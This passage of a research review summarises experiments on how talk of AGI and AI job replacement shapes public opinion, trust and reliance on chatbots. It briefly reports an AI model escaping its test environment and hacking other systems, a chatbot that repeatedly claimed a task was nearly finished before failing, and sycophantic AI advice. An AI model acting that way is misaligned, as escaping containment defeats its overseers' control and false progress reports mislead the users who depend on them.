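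The effects differed by country. In Japan, people who came to expect more job replacement also expected higher inflation and became more willing to use generative AI at work. In the United States, they expected weaker demand for labour in the short term and thought their own jobs would require less skill, but they were no more willing to use or learn the technology. Americans' inflation forecasts did not change significantly on average. A forecast of job losses therefore doesn't always make people resist AI, although people who say they would use a tool may not do so.

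The messages were somewhat misleading. The original estimates were of jobs *exposed* to automation, and Aoki and colleagues changed this to "replaced" because they thought "exposed" was ambiguous. They acknowledge that "replaced" may make AI sound more negative. But both groups read the same word, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them.

There is less evidence on savings, and it comes from ordinary surveys. The Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* uses surveys from December 2024 and December 2025. It finds that, after adjusting for income, age and other factors, workers who worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings. This is surprising because people who fear losing their income usually have a reason to save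 more.

Worried workers may already have been short of money. The survey question also recorded only whether people expected to save *less*, so it would miss anyone who responded to worry by saving more. The result therefore can't establish that fear of AI reduces saving overall, let alone that talk of AGI does.

### Politicians' statements about AI

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic version promised new jobs and policies to promote AI, the pessimistic version predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced version combined the two.

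In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
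| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement had a clear effect on what people said they wanted, but not on their willingness to sign a petition. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, since only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness. Only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed a petition on Change.org, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read.

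Some of the 12.1-point effect may also come from memory. Respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, and shortly afterwards had to write arguments for or against intervention. Someone who has just answered questions about job losses is likely to mention them, whether or not the statement was persuasive. The statements had no significant effect on how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs.

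The effects on particular policies are harder to interpret. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the statements did not increase demand for redistribution, but their results show a small increase after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Perhaps thinking about AI and jobs makes people favour government help more, whatever the politician promises.

About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey, and the researchers found no remaining differences in policy preferences. If these people were spread across the groups in the original proportions, the margin of error for the pessimistic statement's effect was almost 5 points. The researchers would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but they could have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the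 surveys, and either could have weakened the message's effect.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of AGI-centred warnings often argue that fear of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes this criticism, quotes a *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

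*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those harms would be.

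The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, which should have fallen if the distraction argument were right.

| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
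| 1 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the hypotheses were true, about three would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance.

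Only one of the seven effects is negative, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and its 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 excludes one that large. Half of the second experiment's participants were British and all of the third's were American, so a difference between countries may explain the discrepancy, but chance is a simpler explanation.

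This is strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make readers care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the critics' broader argument, because people can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. A fairer test would make people divide a fixed budget between the risks, or examine whether lawmakers who take up one neglect the other.

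Fear of catastrophe may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks to jobs and children had the most. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and respond better to dangers they can relate to their own lives. This may be right, but comparing themes doesn't show why one did better. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigns on such issues, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that worked.

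### The word "AGI" and the developer as speaker

No published experiment seems to have varied the word "AGI" or "superintelligence" while keeping the rest of the message the same, or to have randomly varied whether the speaker was an AI developer. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied the speaker, but it compared a scientist with a journalist, on the topic of AI and the environment.

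Experiments with other words suggest that vocabulary alone has little effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked Americans whether society should carefully manage "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots", and the term used did not change the answers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 815 people descriptions of AI with or without humanlike language, and the language made no substantial difference to their views. A separate text about AI's dangers did shift people's views. These results may not apply to "AGI", because readers who know the term will think of a more powerful technology than today's AI, and readers who don't may ignore it.

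The closest evidence on how people respond to developers' warnings comes from focus groups. In July 2026, the research firm Engagious tested a script that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, which was much more persuasive.

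Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Participants supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Among these people, at least, support for regulation didn't depend on believing in AGI.

The timeline experiment can approximate one part of an AGI-centred message, the claim that machines will soon do most human work. It can't show how attributing that claim to a company would change its effect. Menon and Zhang attributed their forecasts to experts, whom people may trust more than company executives, but a company's warning about its own product may seem unusually honest. The experiment also leaves out the promises of cures and prosperity that often accompany talk of AGI.

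Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by writing one paragraph in four versions, with either "AGI" or "advanced AI" as the term and either a chief executive or a professor as the speaker. With about 3,100 participants, less than a third of Battiston and colleagues' sample, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation from changing either the term or the speaker. Testing whether the term's effect depends on the speaker would take about four times as many participants.

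### Brief messages and newer models

Most of these experiments measured the effect of reading one short text. For example, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 among people who read that it "could spell the end of humanity" and 2.59 among those who read that it could solve many of the world's problems. Neither group differed significantly from people who read no such claim. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the effects may have been small because people saw each message only once and briefly. Short readings also did not significantly change AI experts' beliefs in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

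Outside an experiment, people may hear about AGI for years. The control group has also heard many of these messages, so the comparison measures the effect of one more. This makes it hard to use these results to settle the dispute between Sacks and Amodei. Years of warnings could have changed public opinion a lot even if another paragraph now changes it very little. The effect of repeated messages could also wear off.

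The fieldwork is old as well. All the main experiments date from 2024, and a recent publication can contain even older data. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports survey experiments from July 2022 to March 2023, some of them from before ChatGPT's release. People who have since watched AI do part of their own job may find a near date more believable than Menon and Zhang's respondents did, or they may have firmer opinions that a message can't easily change.

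A newer experiment, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, ran from 16 to 27 June 2026. It assigned participants to one of three video conditions and also varied what they learned about capital. The researchers planned to measure expectations about work and income, views on redistribution and AI regulation, and whether people signed up to improve their skills. Signing up is closer to a real decision about work than most of the answers in the earlier experiments. The registry entry contains no results.

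## Experiments and usage studies on trust and reliance

What people say about AI is a poor guide to how they respond to a chatbot's answers. To measure reliance, researchers have to observe people using a real or sham system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) did this after showing people different messages about AI. The messages concerned today's language models rather than AGI, so any evidence about AGI framing is indirect.

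### Machines, tools and companions

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly divided 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video under five minutes long, and the fourth watched nothing. The machine video explained that a language model produces text by predicting the next word. The tool video suggested uses such as summarising text, and the companion video presented models as social partners that might genuinely connect with people. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

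The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other three groups. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), but not bodily ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were also inferring capacities that it had not mentioned.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a task. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a prewritten response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, and half contained contradictions, including some of the right ones and some of the wrong ones. The team counted people as relying on Theta when their final answer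 matched Theta's.

The videos made no clear difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76 percent of the time with no video, 75 percent after the machine video, 74 percent after the tool video and 77 percent after the companion video. Each group gave about 1,200 answers, so the margin of error for a difference between two groups is at least 3.4 percentage points, and probably more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points.

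The match rate also overstates how much people relied on Theta, because someone who ignored it and guessed would still match it half the time. If everyone either followed Theta or guessed, the overall rate of 75.5 percent would mean that about 51 percent of answers came from following it. Chen and colleagues did not ask people for their own answer before showing them Theta's, so they couldn't tell following from guessing.

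The machine video did have an effect when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement was 85 percent for consistent responses and 62 percent for inconsistent ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement fell from 87 to 57 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that describing models as machines encourages scepticism.

This scepticism did not clearly help. Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones, so rejecting more of them indiscriminately would have lost as many correct answers as it avoided wrong ones. Participants got about 45 percent of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself, slightly worse than guessing. A contradiction may be a better sign of error with a real chatbot.

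### How belief, trust and reliance can come apart

The tool and companion videos show how misleading it can be to infer one of these from another.

| Measure | Tool video | Companion video |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities attributed to models, before using Theta (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Trust in models' output (1–7) | 4.77 | 4.31 |
| Answers matching Theta's (percent) | 74.4 | 76.6 |

The two groups relied on Theta about equally, though the first row would lead one to expect more reliance from companion viewers, and the second row more from tool viewers. The trust ratings come from the first experiment and the other two rows from the second, which had different participants, so the table can't show that any one person distrusted Theta and followed it anyway.

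Belief may still have a weak effect on reliance. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models matched Theta more often, and each extra point on the scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of a match. If that relationship were causal, the half-point difference between the two videos would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, and the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

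Trust and reliance tend to go together. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, the correlation between trusting the system and following its recommendation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed it. People who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who distrusts a system can still accept its answer after checking it.

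### Placebo studies

Earlier researchers used sham AI to study expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave online participants word puzzles and analysed the results of 255 people. They told one group that an AI would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and another that it would do so by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. A third group expected no help. There was no AI, and everyone got the same puzzles.

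People who believed in the error-based AI had higher expectations of their own performance than the control group, and they also rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either measure, although the paper's introduction reports higher expectations with both stories. In a second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the webcam story, and they rated their own performance higher with it. Neither experiment found an effect on errors.

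Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower people's expectations of an AI that was in fact a sham. They told about half of their 64 participants that it had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In both groups, people did somewhat better at recognising letters when they thought the AI was on, and a statistical model of their decisions suggested that they were gathering information faster. The negative description also failed to lower expectations in an online repeat with 95 people. Participants seem to have already had a high opinion of AI, which one negative description did not change.

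*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) had 28 students use the same computer mouse three times, twice after being falsely told that AI was supporting them. The false story raised expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Speed, accuracy, perceived workload and usability did not differ significantly, although some students described the supposed AI mouse as "smoother" or "faster" in interviews. With 28 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects.

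These studies are good evidence that the promise of AI help raises expectations, but they measure performance more than reliance. A mouse gives no advice that its user could accept or reject. An experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, which von Felten and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring reliance. It found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how far they followed its advice.

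### Priming and later tests of messages

In 2023, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues tested how descriptions of a chatbot's motives affect the people who use it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they told each of 310 participants that a mental-health chatbot either cared about them, had no motives or would try to manipulate them, then asked them to talk to it for about half an hour. About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Of those told that the chatbot cared, 88 percent believed it, compared with 44 percent of those told that it was manipulative.

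The supplementary data for *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023) include average trustworthiness ratings from 1 to 7.

| What the researchers said | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot cares | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The message affected trust in GPT-3 but made no significant difference with ELIZA, perhaps because ELIZA was too clumsy for what participants were told about its motives to matter. If so, ambitious claims should become more persuasive as models improve. Conversation length did not differ significantly between the messages for either chatbot, but it is a weak measure of use here because participants had a set task.

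Grouping the GPT-3 users by what they ended up believing about the chatbot gives a much larger difference in trust, 5.17 for "caring" against 2.38 for "manipulative". That comparison is less reliable, because some users may have decided the chatbot was manipulative only after an unpleasant conversation with it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on warning labels for an AI that tends to tell users what they want to hear. The two warnings that were more explicit lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the AI's advice swayed people.

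What people are told about an AI can change how much they rely on it, though. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and security. The AI-written share of their texts was 20 percent lower on average. Most of the suggestions were neutral on those values, so the chart itself probably led people to write more of their own words. The size of the effect is uncertain because each of the four groups had only 34 to 40 people.

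*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems that the researchers described as more accurate. The results may be mixed because people can use a claim about accuracy or biased suggestions to judge the output in front of them, while hearing that language models are companions doesn't help them decide whether Theta is right about the stomach. AGI-centred messages could resemble either kind, depending on whether people take them as claims about the product they are using.

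### Why daily users carry on despite errors

Real users have months to learn what a chatbot gets wrong, far longer than the minutes a laboratory task lasts. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on diaries, interviews, and home and office visits with 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. Participants mostly said they kept using AI because it made them feel more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling often outweighed concerns about accuracy.

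One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received a made-up figure in investment advice said the error couldn't break their trust because they had never had any.

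Beacock and colleagues conclude that trust alone can't explain how people use chatbots over time. The interviews support that conclusion for committed users, but everyone in the sample already used AI every day, so it would have missed someone who gave up after a failed presentation. Chen and colleagues' second experiment had the opposite bias, since it excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. Beacock and three of the eight co-authors worked for Google, which sells a chatbot. The findings also depend on people's own accounts of why they do things.

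Many participants worried about what AI would do to society, from job losses to human extinction, but did not plan to change how they used it. Frightening messages about AI's future may therefore have little effect on daily users' habits, even when users believe the messages.

### How often users question an answer

Conversation records avoid the problem of self-report. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and come from two existing collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people had shared publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute.

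An AI model sorted the users' replies. When an answer contained a claim or recommendation that a user could check, users questioned it in 28.7 percent of replies, by asking for evidence or confirmation or by disputing it. Heavy questioning was more common in conversations about technical help or information than in those about writing. About 32 percent of the chatbots' answers appeared to refer to research, experts or some other authority (perhaps closer to 21 percent after allowing for false matches), but only 1.3 percent included a web address.

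The 71.3 percent figure does not measure over-reliance, because the answers may have been correct and users may have checked them elsewhere. A human reviewer agreed with the model's label for about nine in ten of the replies it had marked as questioning, but nobody measured how many questioning replies the model missed.

Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that got no reply. This excludes people who copy an answer and leave, as the tenant asking about her landlord did. They may rely on chatbots the most. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with an answer that got no reply, about one answer in six is missing. People who share or contribute conversations may also differ from other users.

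Developers have much larger records, but outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. Neither total user numbers nor breakdowns of requests by purpose show whether anyone follows a chatbot's advice. Biswas and Lin, for example, use a scheme by Chatterji and colleagues that divides requests into asking, doing and expressing. The developer of a coding tool could get closer to measuring reliance by recording whether users keep the code the tool writes, but would still not know what those users had heard about AI.

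### From AGI messages to patterns of use

Talk of AGI could make people rely more on chatbots through belief and trust only if it raised their expectations of AI, they applied those expectations to the product they use, they trusted the product more as a result, and they acted on that trust.

There is decent evidence that messages can change beliefs, since the companion video did so twice, nine months apart. But the effect may fade as people gain experience with AI. Companion viewers who had already worked with Theta rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, while those who had not rated them at 5.83. Theta was wrong half the time, so a better system might have weakened the message less. Forecasts aren't always as effective as the video. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, forecasting an earlier date for job-replacing AI did not make people more worried.

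The evidence is weakest on whether claims about AI's future affect trust in present products, because these experiments varied descriptions of existing or supposedly existing systems. A prediction of AGI by 2030 could make today's chatbot seem almost superhuman, remind people that it is not yet AGI, or put them off using it. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), based on interviews with Chinese middle-school students, suggested that claims such as "AI will replace humans" can disturb teenagers' trust and lead some to use chatbots less. This interpretation comes from the interviews; the effect was not measured, and most of the students rarely gave up on chatbots even after bad answers.

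The later steps have some support, but an effect that passes through all of them would probably be small. Suppose a message raises expectations by 0.4 standard deviations, expectations and trust have a correlation of 0.4, and trust and reliance have the 0.425 correlation from the fact-checking experiment. If both correlations were entirely causal, the effect on reliance would be

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.068 standard deviations

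An experiment would need about 6,800 people, split into two groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect this small. Chen and colleagues' second experiment had roughly one-eleventh as many people, split into four groups. Across a billion users, the effect could still change many decisions.

AGI-centred messages might have a larger effect by leading people to start using AI systems. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because they gave participants a system to use. A manager who expects AGI soon may buy AI tools for a whole department, and the staff may come to depend on them whatever they believe about AGI.

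Usage records could show such a rise, but not whether AGI-centred messages or better models caused it. A developer could separate the two effects by randomly assigning users to see either an AGI-centred message or a plain product description, then comparing how the two groups use the same model over several months.
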